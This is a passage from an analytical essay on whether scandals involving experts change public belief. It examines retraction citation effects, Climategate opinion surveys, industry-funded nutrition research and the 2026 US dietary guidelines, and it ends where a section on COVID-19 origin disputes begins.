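Experts can mark down a colleague by citing him less. Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger, in *The career effects of scandal* (2017), studied academic life scientists who had a paper retracted. They compared these scientists' earlier, unretracted papers with papers by similar scientists who had no retractions. Citations to the earlier work fell by about 10%. Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones when the retraction involved misconduct, but status made no detectable difference after an honest mistake.

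This agrees with the source model in two ways. Misconduct in one paper is some evidence about an author's other papers, so a partial discount makes sense. An eminent scientist, whom colleagues had thought especially reliable, also has more credibility to lose. A loss of 10% is small compared with the reaction of Barnes and colleagues' participants, for whom fraud in an earlier paper was as damaging as fraud in the study itself. Peers can test a suspect result themselves, as Hardwig points out, which would explain such a difference. But citations and attitude ratings are too different to compare directly. A biologist may also stop citing a disgraced colleague out of embarrassment but still believe his results, or keep citing him only because everybody else does.

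### When changing the messenger makes no difference

In a recent American experiment, it hardly mattered who delivered a message, though it should matter if people's beliefs depend on their sources. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave some of their 2,142 participants a short text about AI and the environment. Half of the texts stressed AI's potential to save energy in buildings. The others warned about its electricity use, for example that adding AI to every Google search would consume as much electricity as Ireland. Each text named either scientific research or a news article as its source.

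Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). The table shows how much each text changed the average rating compared with a control group that read nothing.

| Source named in the text | Effect of the favourable text | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific research | +20.4 | −28.4 |
| News article | +20.7 | −30.4 |

The content mattered a great deal. The warnings even made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, which the texts did not discuss. The source mattered for only one of the many outcomes, the preference for an AI-enabled fridge, and that single difference could easily be a coincidence.

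This result doesn't show that scandals leave beliefs alone, because neither source in the experiment was involved in one. Both were respectable, and the news articles reported scientists' work with the same figures. If participants thought the two about equally reliable, the source model also predicts that swapping one for the other would change nothing. The experiment could have tested the effect of a scandal by using a text that named the same scientist with and without a secret payment from an electricity company.

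Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019), a study that Brodeur and colleagues cite, comes closer. It varied how knowledgeable and trustworthy the messenger was when encouraging households to choose a more efficient heating system. The messenger made no difference, but the framing of the message did. People can weigh the costs and savings of a heating system for themselves, so they may have had less need to rely on anybody's word.

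### Which scandals change which judgements

Much of the apparent disagreement among these studies comes from their having measured different things.

| Study and what people learned | Trust in the person | Trust in the institution or field | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues: fraud or a paid consultancy | Not reported | Not reported | Fell moderately |
| Barnes and colleagues: a poor degree or a reputation for sloppiness | Not reported | Not reported | Hardly changed |
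| Attari and colleagues: high energy use at home | Fell sharply | Not reported | Not reported; support for policies fell slightly |
| Fancourt and colleagues: an adviser's breach of lockdown | Not reported | Fell | Not reported |
| Anvari and Lakens: failed replications | Not reported | Fell for past research | Not reported for any single claim |
| Egelhofer and colleagues: strangers' abuse of a scientist | Fell | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |

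Only Egelhofer and colleagues measured all three outcomes, and the scientists in their study had done nothing wrong. The evidence that scandals damage belief in claims comes almost entirely from accusations of fraud or financial interest. The evidence that hypocrisy does harm comes from questions about people, governments and policies. Together, these findings don't show that a hypocritical expert makes the public doubt the danger.

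If the residents learn that a filter company secretly paid the toxicologist, many will probably doubt her warning as well as her character, especially if they heard it only from her. If they learn that she gives her own children tap water, they will probably call her a hypocrite, and a few may stop buying bottled water. The carbon-footprint experiments don't show whether they would also think kidney cancer less likely.

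## Climategate and belief in global warming

In November 2009, someone broke into a server at the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit in England and put more than a thousand emails and other documents online. The unit was a leading source of data on global warming, and governments were about to meet in Copenhagen to negotiate a climate treaty.

In the most damaging email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in certain tree-ring records, which scientists use to estimate temperatures from before there were thermometers, but many people thought he meant a decline in the earth's temperature. In recent decades some of the tree-ring records had fallen while thermometer readings rose, and Jones had made a graph that used thermometer readings for those years. This did not hide any cooling, but it did hide a reason to doubt the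 tree-ring records, since records that did not reflect the recent warming might not reflect earlier warm periods either. Critics also accused the scientists of suppressing research they disagreed with and of conspiring to delete emails that people had requested under freedom of information law.

Several inquiries followed. Pennsylvania State University cleared Michael Mann, an American climatologist who had corresponded with Jones. In Britain, a review chaired by the former civil servant Muir Russell reported in July 2010 that it did not doubt the scientists' honesty or rigour. But it criticised them and their university for a consistent lack of openness, and called Jones's graph misleading because it did not explain the substitution. Pollsters had done most of their surveys by then, so the answers show how people reacted to the allegations.

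In December 2009, within weeks of the emails' release, news outlets reported an error by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC had wrongly said in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers were likely to disappear by 2035. Because the two stories broke so close together, researchers can't cleanly separate their effects in surveys from 2010.

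### The case that Climategate lowered belief

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared two online surveys of American adults. The first had 2,164 respondents in October and November 2008. The second had 1,001 respondents from late December 2009 to early January 2010, about a month after the story reached the mainstream press.

Between the surveys, the share who said that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%, and the share who said it was not rose from 10% to 20%. The share of believers who were very or extremely sure also fell, from about 72% in 2008 to 59% in the second survey, so confident believers went from about 51% of all adults to 34%. Trust in scientists as a source of information about global warming fell by 9 points, to 74%.

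These changes alone do not show that the emails caused them, so Leiserowitz and colleagues also asked about the emails directly. Only 29% of adults had heard of the story, and about a quarter had followed it at least a little. The next questions went only to this quarter (236 people), so the results have a margin of error of about 6 points.

| Effect that followers of the story reported | Share of followers | Approximate share of all adults |
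|---|---|---|
| More certain that global warming is not happening | 47% | 12% |
| No influence on their certainty | 41% | 10% |
| More certain that global warming is happening | 11% | 3% |
| Less trust in climate scientists | 53% | 13% |

Reactions to Climategate depended heavily on politics. Among people who had followed the story, 80% of conservatives and 9% of liberals said they had lost trust in climate scientists. The best predictor of lost trust was an individualistic worldview, followed by conservative ideology. Leiserowitz and colleagues compare the emails to a Rorschach test, in which people see different things in the same inkblot. They conclude that the scandal deepened a decline in belief in global warming that also had other causes.

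Sixty-nine percent of followers agreed that scientists had changed their results to make global warming look worse, which would be serious research misconduct. In the experiments by Barnes and colleagues, an accusation of fraud was one of the charges that lowered belief in the claim itself, so some loss of belief would be expected here. Yet at least 22% of followers agreed that scientists had changed their results but did not say that the story had made them more certain that global warming wasn't happening. Some of them may already have been completely certain of that, and others may have kept believing in global warming despite what they thought of the scientists.

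### The case that it hardly mattered

Telephone surveys led Jon Krosnick, a Stanford professor who studies public opinion, to a different conclusion. *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (Shwartz, 2010) describes a survey of 1,055 adults that ran from 17 to 29 November 2009, just as the emails came out. Belief in global warming had fallen since 2008, but only from 80% to 75%. The share who trusted what scientists say about the environment at least a moderate amount had risen from 68% to 70%.

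According to Krosnick, the whole drop in belief occurred among the 30% of Americans who had little or no trust in scientists. Most of these people still thought the planet had been warming, but fewer thought so than a year before. Krosnick guessed that few Americans knew about the emails and even fewer cared.

The November survey took place too early to show the scandal's full effect, since many respondents would not yet have heard the news. A second survey of 1,000 adults in June 2010 is better evidence. The Woods Institute for the Environment's *Selected results from survey on public perceptions of climate change* (2010) puts belief at 74% and trust at 71%, both within a point of the November figures. Allowing for sampling error, belief is unlikely to have fallen by more than about 5 points between the two surveys, although the November figure may already include a small effect from the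 first days of the scandal.

About a third of the June respondents remembered hearing about the emails. In *Trust in Scientists*, Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group reports that 71% of those people could not recall any details, so only about a tenth of the public could. Only 9% of all respondents said the emails showed climate scientists should not be trusted.

### Why the surveys disagree

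Differences between the survey questions probably explain part of the gap between a 14-point fall and a 5-point fall. Leiserowitz and colleagues defined global warming as the idea that average temperatures have been rising for 150 years, may rise further, and may change the climate. They then asked whether it was happening and offered "don't know" as an answer, which 23% chose in the second survey. Krosnick asked whether the earth had "probably" been warming over the past century, and in November 2009 all but 3% of respondents said either that it had or that it had not.

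Someone who goes from 90% to 60% confident that global warming is happening can still tell Krosnick's interviewer that it has probably been happening, but might tick "don't know" in the other survey. Krosnick's question would therefore miss many people who became less confident but still think warming is more likely than not. However, Krosnick argues that a good question asks about one thing at a time in simple language. The other survey's question doesn't, because its definition of global warming covers the past, the future and the climate. Someone might accept that the world warmed over the past century but doubt the prediction.

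The trust questions also differ. *Question Wording*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, shows that Krosnick asked about "the things that scientists say about the environment", while Leiserowitz and colleagues asked about scientists as a source of information on global warming. A person who had stopped believing climate scientists but still believed biologists about river pollution could reasonably answer the two questions differently.

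Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. Leiserowitz and colleagues ran their second survey when the scandal was fresh, so they may have measured a brief reaction that had ended before Krosnick's June survey. They also mention two polls, one of them Krosnick's November survey, that different organisations took two weeks apart. The polls used an identical question and showed an 11% drop in trust in what scientists say about the environment. If the drop was real, it had disappeared by June, but it may only have been a difference between the two pollsters' samples.

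The 9-point fall in trust in scientists is less striking because the same research found similar falls for groups that had not written the emails. *American opinion cools on global warming* (2010), a Yale University announcement, reports that trust in the mainstream news media as a source on global warming fell by 11 points and trust in television weather reporters by 10. (It gives the fall for scientists as 8.) Some of the anger at scientists may have spread to other people who talk about the climate, but a general loss of trust during a bad year would produce the same pattern.

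The two teams' results were much closer when they asked about the emails directly. Leiserowitz and colleagues found that about 13% of adults said they trusted climate scientists less because of the story, and Krosnick found that 9% thought it showed the scientists should not be trusted. If overall trust stayed at about 70% while 9% of the public drew that conclusion, most of that 9% had probably distrusted scientists already.

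Self-reports of influence are weak evidence because people are often wrong about why they hold a view. Someone who had rejected global warming for years might also truthfully tell a pollster that the emails had made him more certain, but he would not have contributed to the fall in belief.

### A group that was paying attention

Most of the public missed the story or took in little of it, so results for the public as a whole could hide a strong reaction among those who understood it. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) offers a way to check, using a survey of television weather forecasters in two professional associations. The survey was about to begin when the scandal broke, and the researchers added questions about it. In January and February 2010, 571 of the 1,373 eligible forecasters responded.

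Eighty-two percent of the forecasters had heard of Climategate, compared with 29% of the public, and nearly all of those forecasters had followed the story. Of those who followed it, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, close to the 47% among members of the public who followed it. Only 2% of the forecasters who followed it said it had made them more certain that global warming was happening. About a third of all the forecasters who took part therefore said the story had moved them away from believing in global warming.

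| Forecasters who followed the story | Share more certain that global warming is not happening |
|---|---|
| Liberals | 15% |
| Moderates | 43% |
| Conservatives | 57% |
| Believe that global warming is happening | 25% |
| Don't know whether it is happening | 46% |
| Believe that it is not happening | 74% |

The figure for moderates counts against the view that scandals don't change beliefs. That view is consistent with partisans finding confirmation of what they already think, but moderates had no strong ideological reason to welcome the emails. A quarter of the forecasters who still believed in global warming also said they had become less sure of it.

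The lower half of the table is harder to interpret than it looks because Maibach and colleagues measured belief only after the scandal. The forecasters who said global warming was not happening therefore include any whom the emails had persuaded, and it is unclear from the 74% how much of the effect was on people who already disbelieved. Forecasters who had followed the story also trusted climate scientists less than those who had not (2.8 versus 3.2 on a four-point scale), but Maibach and colleagues accept that distrust may have led them to follow the story.

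Scientific training made no detectable difference. Forecasters with the most demanding professional certificate were about as likely to be influenced as those with none. Predicting next week's weather requires little knowledge of tree rings, and most forecasters probably depend on climate scientists much as other people do. Maibach and colleagues surveyed the forecasters six to ten weeks after the story broke and warn that they may have measured the effect at its peak. A later survey of the same forecasters would be needed to show whether it lasted.

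### How quickly people lost interest

Public attention to Climategate faded quickly. *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (Kelly, 2014) describes how William Anderegg and Gregory Goldsmith used Google's records to count searches for "climategate" in November and December 2009. The number halved every six days and after 22 days was a tenth of its peak. Interest in the golfer Tiger Woods's affair, which became news at about the same time, faded at the same rate from a much higher peak.

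Anderegg and Goldsmith also counted searches for "global warming hoax". These rose briefly when the emails came out, but people made more of them in the year before the scandal than in the year after. Goldsmith took this to suggest that scepticism had not changed in the long term.

That goes further than the data allow. Hope (2014) points out in *What Google searches can (and can't) reveal about climate skepticism* that people who search for a hoax may want evidence of one or may want to see it debunked. When Hope searched for "climategate", the fifth result was a site that rebuts sceptics' arguments. People may also stop searching because they have made up their minds. Goldsmith himself told Hope to be very careful about inferring motives from searches. The search counts do show that few people were looking for new information about the emails by January. This fits Krosnick's finding that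 most people who remembered the story could not say what was in it.

A small group stayed interested in Climategate. *Conspiratory fascination versus public interest* (Lewandowsky, 2014), a reply to Anderegg and Goldsmith, contrasted the public's short attention with that of sceptical blogs. According to DeSmog's *Climate Deniers Still Tout Debunked Conspiracy 5 Years On* (2014), fascination with the affair was still growing on those blogs. Their readers, unlike most other people, got the repeated reminders that stop people from forgetting a discredited source.

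### Recession, weather and party leaders

Belief in global warming had begun to fall before the emails leaked. Leiserowitz and colleagues say that Gallup found a decline in the spring of 2009 and Pew also found one well before December. Their own comparison starts in 2008, so whatever caused that earlier decline must account for some of the 14-point drop.

The recession may explain the fall in belief. American unemployment rose from 6.6% in October 2008 to about 10%. The political scientists Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued in 2012 that economic insecurity was the most likely cause, and that belief would recover when the labour market did. Leiserowitz and colleagues cite county-level research that also linked high unemployment to declining concern for the environment.

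Evidence on individuals gives less support to this explanation. In 2011, researchers re-interviewed 1,043 of the people who had answered the 2008 survey to see who had changed their minds. Neither personal financial losses nor a worsening local economy did much to predict a loss of belief in global warming, and shifts in political cues explained it better. However, this kind of comparison can detect only effects that were stronger for people or places hit harder by the recession. If the financial crisis frightened the whole country about equally, people with safe jobs may have changed their minds as often as people without them.

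Krosnick's preferred explanation for the fall in belief was the weather. In his 2008 survey, 58% of respondents said that the world had been warmer over the past three years than before, but only 43% said so in November 2009. He attributed the fall in belief to people who distrust scientists and so rely more on what they notice themselves. That is sensible if they distrust the experts, although a few cool years are poor evidence about a century of warming. The 2008 survey took place in summer, which may have exaggerated the change.

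The weather does not explain the timing well. The United States was slightly warmer than average in 2009, and that November was the third warmest on record. December was unusually cold and snowy in much of the country. This may have affected the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues at the end of the month, but not the earlier polls that found a decline. Brulle and colleagues found that extreme weather had no effect on their quarterly index of public concern. Their measures included heat waves and floods, so the result doesn't directly contradict Krosnick, who wrote about people's impressions of whether the world was getting warmer.

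Brulle and colleagues attributed most of the change in public concern about climate change to political leaders. Brulle and Jenkins (2012) summarize the research in *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change*. They report that concern began to decline in late 2007 and fell sharply in 2008. It rose briefly in 2009, when Democrats were pushing a climate bill through the House, and fell again in the second half of the year, when Republicans campaigned against the Senate's bill.

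That campaign and the leak happened at about the same time, and a quarterly index cannot separate the effects of two events in the same quarter. The statistical result is also less secure than the summary suggests, because none of the explanations remained statistically significant when Brulle and colleagues added the previous quarter's concern to their model. They give technical reasons for leaving it out, but their finding depends on that choice. The index also measures concern rather than belief.

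The emails also provided material for the campaign. Senator James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, used them to call for a criminal investigation of 17 climate scientists. But belief and concern had both fallen before the leak, so the campaign would probably have had some success without the emails.

### Whether the fall lasted

Belief in global warming began to recover soon after Climategate, which suggests that the emails did not permanently discredit climate science. The table combines the figures from Leiserowitz and colleagues with the latest in the series, from *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026) by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University.

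| US adults who say that global warming is | Autumn 2008 | Winter 2009–10 | May 2011 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happening | 71% | 57% | 64% | 68% |
| Caused mostly by human activities | 57% | 47% | 47% | 59% |

By May 2011, less than 18 months after the scandal, belief in global warming had recovered half of its fall. Unemployment was still high then, so belief recovered sooner than a purely economic explanation would suggest. The timing is roughly what one would expect if the scandal had caused part of the fall and people were forgetting it, although the end of political campaigns or cold winters could also explain the recovery.

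The share who believe in global warming in April 2026 is within sampling error of the 2008 figure. The share who say it is not happening rose from 10% in 2008 to 16%, an increase too large to be chance. It seems that either some people moved from uncertainty to disbelief and stayed there, or younger sceptics replaced older people who were unsure. After more than 16 years of argument about climate policy, nobody could tell how much of that change the emails caused.

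Other survey series show little sign of lasting damage. Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group found that trust in what scientists say about the environment was 72% in 2006 and 74% in 2020. Gallup (2026) reports that 61% of Americans think the effects of global warming have already begun, up from 48% in 1997, and that 44% worry about it a great deal. Worry has been higher only in 2017 and 2020 since the question was first asked in 1989, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record high* (2026).

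National averages could hide a lasting effect on conservatives, who reacted most strongly to the emails. Gallup finds that the share of Republicans who worry a great deal about global warming fell from an average of 15% from 2009 to 2016 to 11% since then, with a record low of 6% in 2026. Among Democrats, the average rose from 49% to 69%. Growing partisanship would account for both changes. Climategate doesn't explain the Democratic increase, and the Republican decline continued long after most people had stopped thinking about the scandal.

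### How many people could have changed their minds

In surveys, about a quarter of American adults said they had followed the story, and about 12% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening. These figures give a rough estimate of how far the emails could have lowered belief when their effect was greatest.

Some of that 12% would not have changed their answer to a question about belief. Among the forecasters who said the story had pushed them towards disbelief, about a third still said that global warming was happening. If the public was similar, at most 8% of adults could have stopped saying yes because of the emails. Many of that 8% would not have said yes beforehand, since 29% of the public did not in 2008 and the doubters were probably the most willing to believe the worst of the scientists. If half of the 8% would not have said yes beforehand, the emails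 caused about 4 points of the 14-point fall in belief.

No direct evidence supports the guess of one half, and the public may not resemble weather forecasters. But 4 points is consistent with Krosnick's surveys, which do not rule out a fall of up to about 5 points between November and June. A temporary effect of a few points is therefore more plausible than either no effect or one that explains most of the decline.

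A small fall in belief was also roughly what the evidence justified. NASA and the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration publish their own analyses of global temperatures, so a reader who disregarded all of the East Anglia unit's work still had good reason to think the planet was warming. The three analyses share some weather-station readings, so they aren't fully independent, but the leaked emails gave no reason to think the thermometers were wrong.

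The estimate leaves out people whom the scandal reached only indirectly. For example, someone who heard on the radio that a senator wanted climate scientists investigated, but never learned why, would have told pollsters that he had heard nothing about the emails.

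## Industry money and belief about food

In the best-known nutrition research scandals, unlike in Climategate, the disgraced experts had taken money from a company or trade group and had played down a danger. Exposing them should therefore make people worry more about the food.

### The sugar industry's review

In the 1960s, scientists disagreed about whether fat or sugar did more to cause heart disease. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz, 2016) used internal documents to show that a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, had paid Harvard nutritionists to review the evidence. Their review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease, played down the evidence against sugar and did not disclose the trade group's funding. According to Scientific American's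 *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the group initiated the work, examined drafts and made clear that it wanted to protect sugar's reputation. The nutritionist Marion Nestle (no relation to the food company) called the documents a "smoking gun" but was still not convinced that sugar is a poison.

Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, doubt that the sugar industry's money changed the Harvard group's science, according to CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018). The group had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect, a result that dismayed the dairy industry, which had funded the work. The sugar industry heard of the findings later and then paid the scientists to review the literature. Journals did not yet require authors to disclose such payments.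 Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio (2018), in *The sugar industry’s influence on policy*, replied that the historians had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary.

If the historians have the order of events right, the sugar industry found scientists who already held a convenient opinion and paid them to spread it. That makes the scientists look more honest, but their review is still a poor guide to the evidence, because the industry would hardly have paid someone who blamed sugar. Rejecting the review is no reason to reject the cholesterol study, which is more convincing because its sponsor would have preferred the opposite result.

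### Coca-Cola's energy-balance network

In August 2015, the *New York Times* revealed that Coca-Cola had spent $1.5 million to create the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of academics that presented obesity as an imbalance between calories and exercise, with little attention to what people eat and drink. The group's vice president, Steven Blair, said in a video that there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks contribute to obesity. Fortune (2015) reports that Blair took the video down and retreated from the statement.

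*Science organisations and Coca-Cola's 'war' with the public health community* (Barlow, Serôdio and colleagues, 2018) contains extracts from the company's proposal for the network, which a Coca-Cola executive emailed to a few academics in July 2014. In it, the company called the science of energy balance a "weapon" in a "growing war between the public health community and private industry", and said it wanted the public to see the network as an "honest broker". One of Barlow's co-authors worked for US Right to Know, the campaign group that obtained the proposal through a freedom of information request. He had a reason to choose the most damaging passages, although the wording in them is Coca-Cola's.

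In a February 2015 email, one of the network's leaders wrote that they disclosed Coca-Cola's support but did not want to disclose how much the company gave.

### How much more people should worry

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.70 probability that sugary drinks contribute to obesity, and then watches Blair's video. She thinks there is a 0.5 probability that he is reliable, and assumes that if he isn't, he would deny the link whether or not it exists. Under the source model, her belief that sugary drinks contribute to obesity should fall to 0.54. When she reads about Coca-Cola's funding, she lowers the probability that he is reliable to 0.1, and her belief should rise to 0.68. Discounting his denial further cannot raise it above the 0.70 she started with.

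She could be more confident that Coca-Cola's drinks cause obesity only if the company was more likely to fund such a network when they do. That seems a weak reason, because the company would have wanted to head off taxes and bans whether or not its drinks cause obesity.

A man who never saw the video has nothing to correct, so his credence should stay at 0.70. Most Americans were probably in his position. The network was new, and few people who read about the sugar review in 2016 had ever read the journal that published it. Some may have absorbed the review's message from decades of advice to eat less fat, but they would have struggled to work out how much of that advice depended on it.

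News stories about these scandals also tend to repeat the evidence against the product. A reader may become more worried about sugar because of that evidence rather than the payments. This makes polls and sales figures from before and after 2016 hard to interpret. Soft-drink sales per person in the United States had been falling since the late 1990s, so a further fall after 2016 would not show that the scandals had changed anyone's mind.

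The public often never hears about scientists' financial ties to industry. *The role of trust in health communication* (McComas, 2008) cites an analysis of more than 1,000 newspaper stories about science from 2004 and 2005, which found that journalists typically left out financial interests that the scientists had disclosed in the journals.

### The size of the funding effect

Whether people should discount industry-funded research depends partly on how often it favours the sponsor. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 studies of meat and health from 2014 to 2023. It checked them for industry funding, declared conflicts of interest, and authors who worked for the industry. Most of the industry funding came from bodies that represent producers, such as the American Beef Checkoff, and hardly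 any came directly from meat companies.

| Tie to the meat industry | Number of studies | Conclusion favourable to meat | Neutral or mixed | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared | 78 | 69% | 27% | 4% |
| Unclear | 99 | 23% | 24% | 53% |
| None | 323 | 9% | 27% | 64% |

Teimouri and colleagues found that industry-linked studies had 16.4 times the odds of favouring meat, but they describe these studies as 16 times more likely to do so, which misstates the result. Among studies with industry ties, 54 were favourable and 24 were not, compared with 28 and 295 among those without. Industry-linked studies were therefore about eight times as likely to be favourable (69% against 9%), which is still a very large difference. The odds were 2.25 with industry ties and about 0.09 without, a ratio of about 24, which falls to 16.4 after adjustment for study design and quality. The true odds ratio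 could plausibly be anywhere from 7.5 to 35.8.

The reviewers classified each study's conclusion before they knew about its industry ties, so their expectations were less likely to affect the results. But one person did most of this work, and a colleague checked only a tenth of it. The review also depends on what authors chose to declare. Of the 63 studies that declared meat-industry funding, only 33 also declared a conflict of interest.

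*Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) combined earlier research and found a smaller effect. Sponsored studies favoured the sponsor more often, but the difference could have been due to chance. DeSmog's *Industry-Linked Studies Disproportionately Advocate Meat Consumption* (2026) describes a 2025 review of clinical trials on unprocessed red meat and heart disease, in which trials with industry links were four times more likely to reach a favourable or neutral conclusion. Teimouri told DeSmog that the figure for sugar and drug research is three to four times.

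### Why a sponsored study can still be right

None of these figures shows that any particular study is false. Sponsors can get the conclusions they want by choosing the question. Teimouri gave DeSmog the example of undernourished people, who can benefit from eating meat. A researcher who studies them can roughly predict the result, and the result will be true. A trial in which beef helps malnourished children doesn't contradict a study that links bacon to bowel cancer, but in a count of conclusions, one is favourable to meat and the other unfavourable.

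Teimouri and colleagues did not adjust for the type of meat or the health outcome, so differences in the questions the studies asked could account for much of the gap. Nestle (2026) gives a similar explanation in *Study Finds Meat Industry Funding Strongly Influences Nutrition Research Outcomes*, where she says she thinks food companies are unlikely to sponsor research that might find their products harmful.

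Sponsors can also choose which scientists they pay. McComas describes a study of authors who had written about olestra, a fat substitute made by Procter & Gamble. Eighty percent of the authors who supported olestra had a financial relationship with the company, compared with 21% of neutral authors and 11% of critics. The money may have persuaded some of them, but a company looking for consultants would also approach people who already liked its product.

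Bias can also enter in a paper's conclusion, when authors describe sound results too generously. Teimouri and colleagues assessed only conclusions, and they cite research in which industry ties affected conclusions without necessarily affecting results. They advise journalists and health professionals to look at a study's design, methods and results instead of relying on its conclusion. Readers who can do that have less need to know who funded the study, but they still won't see an unfavourable trial that the sponsor never published.

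Most people can't do that, so it is reasonable for them to give industry-linked studies less weight. If 69% of these studies favour meat, another favourable one adds little information. The three that came out against meat deserve more attention.

### Kellogg's as a research partner

People distrust research with industry involvement, even before they know what it found. In *Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships*, Besley, McCright and colleagues (2017) had 526 Americans read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats are harmful. Each person read one of 15 versions, chosen at random, in which the partners were one or more of Kellogg's, Purdue University, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group.

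Participants then rated the partnership's fairness from 1 to 7, for example by saying whether it would hide findings that didn't suit its members. Including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.92 points. Purdue scored 5.17 alone and 4.23 with Kellogg's. In a second experiment, with 627 people, the research was about the possible health *benefits* of genetically modified grain, and including Kellogg's lowered the rating by 0.73 points.

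In a third experiment, 222 people described the trans-fat partnership's strengths and weaknesses in their own words. When Kellogg's was a partner, 77% made a negative comment, compared with 28% when it wasn't. Several pointed out that the company had a stake in the outcome, much as the source model would suggest. One person wrote that this would make the results "completely invalid", which goes too far, because Kellogg's involvement would have made a finding that trans fats are dangerous more believable. Participants couldn't take this into account, because the research had not produced any results.

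Safeguards restored only part of the lost trust. *Conflict of Interest Mitigation Procedures May Have Little Influence* reports two follow-up experiments on trans fats. The researchers told some participants that the partnership would operate independently of its funders, answer to an independent advisory board, or publish all its data. In the second experiment, some of the 1,076 participants read about two or all three of these measures.

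| Partners in the second experiment | Average fairness, no safeguards | Average fairness, one or more safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue and Kellogg's | 4.45 | 4.61 to 5.20 |
| Purdue and the Union of Concerned Scientists | 5.81 | 5.51 to 5.91 |

On average, the safeguards closed about a third of the gap in ratings between the two partnerships, but the best-protected project with Kellogg's still scored below every project without it. Two or three safeguards did no better than one. Among people who read about the partnership with Kellogg's, the safeguards explained only about 2% of the variation in ratings, but this understates their effect because ratings varied a great deal for other reasons.

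All of these ratings measure how fair people thought the research was, not how safe they thought the food was. Besley and colleagues also measured what they call legitimacy, using statements such as "I would make decisions about my diet based on the results of this partnership". Including Kellogg's in the partnership lowered that score too, apparently by making the research seem less fair. But someone who won't act on a study may still have the same beliefs about trans fats as before. Neither set of experiments measured how dangerous participants thought trans fats were or what they ate.

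### Whether distrust changes belief

The experiments by Barnes and colleagues and by Ecker and colleagues come closer, although neither was about food. They found that exposing a manufacturer's payment to a scientist can weaken belief in a product's benefits. The sugar and Coca-Cola scandals would have to go further and lead people to believe that the products are harmful.

Experts discount industry research too. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent American doctors summaries of trials of invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied how rigorous each trial was and whether the summary named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (a government agency) or no funder. The odds of doctors being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the summary named a company as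 when it named the government agency. Doctors were also less confident in the results, and rated the same methods as less rigorous, when the summary named a company than when it named no funder.

A trial's rigour affected the doctors' answers more than its funding did. The odds of prescribing were about three times as high after a rigorous trial as after a middling one. But the doctors discounted company-funded trials by about as much when they were rigorous as when they were poor. Someone who thinks a claim should be judged apart from its source would say the discount should have been smaller for rigorous trials. The doctors could defend the discount because they had seen only summaries, which don't show what a company left out. The drugs were also imaginary, and doctors might prescribe differently for real patients.

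### The 2026 dietary guidelines

The new Dietary Guidelines for Americans, which the government issued in January 2026, offer a test of whether suspicion of industry makes people less willing to accept advice about food. Journalists reported that some of the scientists who reviewed the evidence had financial ties to the beef and dairy industries. That spring, *One Year In* (2026), by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, surveyed 2,205 adults about the guidelines.

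| Share who support | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The changes overall | 60% | 83% | 37% |
| Eating more beef and whole milk | 62% | 80% | 44% |
| Eating more protein | 85% | 92% | 79% |
| Avoiding or sharply limiting added sugar and highly processed food | 90% | 94% | 89% |

Half of adults agreed that "big agriculture", such as the beef or dairy industry, had influenced the guidelines too much. Since 62% supported the advice on beef and whole milk, at least 12% of adults must have supported it while also thinking industry had too much influence, and the true share could be much higher. Only 37% agreed that the guidelines encourage people to eat too much meat and fat, so at least 13% thought industry had too much influence but did not agree with that criticism.

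The poll did not measure whether people had heard about the reviewers' ties, so some respondents may have been expressing a general suspicion of big business. People may also support a recommendation without believing it is healthy, for example because they like to hear that they can eat more beef. Without an earlier poll that used the same questions, nobody can tell whether the reports of industry ties reduced support for the guidelines, or whether the sugar scandal is part of the reason 90% want less sugar.

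Party loyalty probably explains most of the gap between Republicans and Democrats, because the guidelines came from the Trump administration. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, the share of Democrats who trust the CDC's health recommendations fell from 92% to 34%. The CDC is part of one of the two departments that issued the guidelines, though it did not write them. More Democrats supported the advice on beef and whole milk than trusted the CDC, and nearly all Democrats supported the advice on sugar, which they had heard many times before from people they trusted.

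## Scandals in the dispute over the origin of COVID-19

The nutritionists in the sugar and Coca-Cola scandals had played down a danger. The experts in the COVID-19 dispute agreed that the virus was dangerous and were judging between two explanations of its origin. If people stop believing the experts who favoured one explanation, they should become more likely to believe the other. Some of these experts also had a stake in the answer, because they had funded or worked with the laboratory under suspicion.

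### The two explanations

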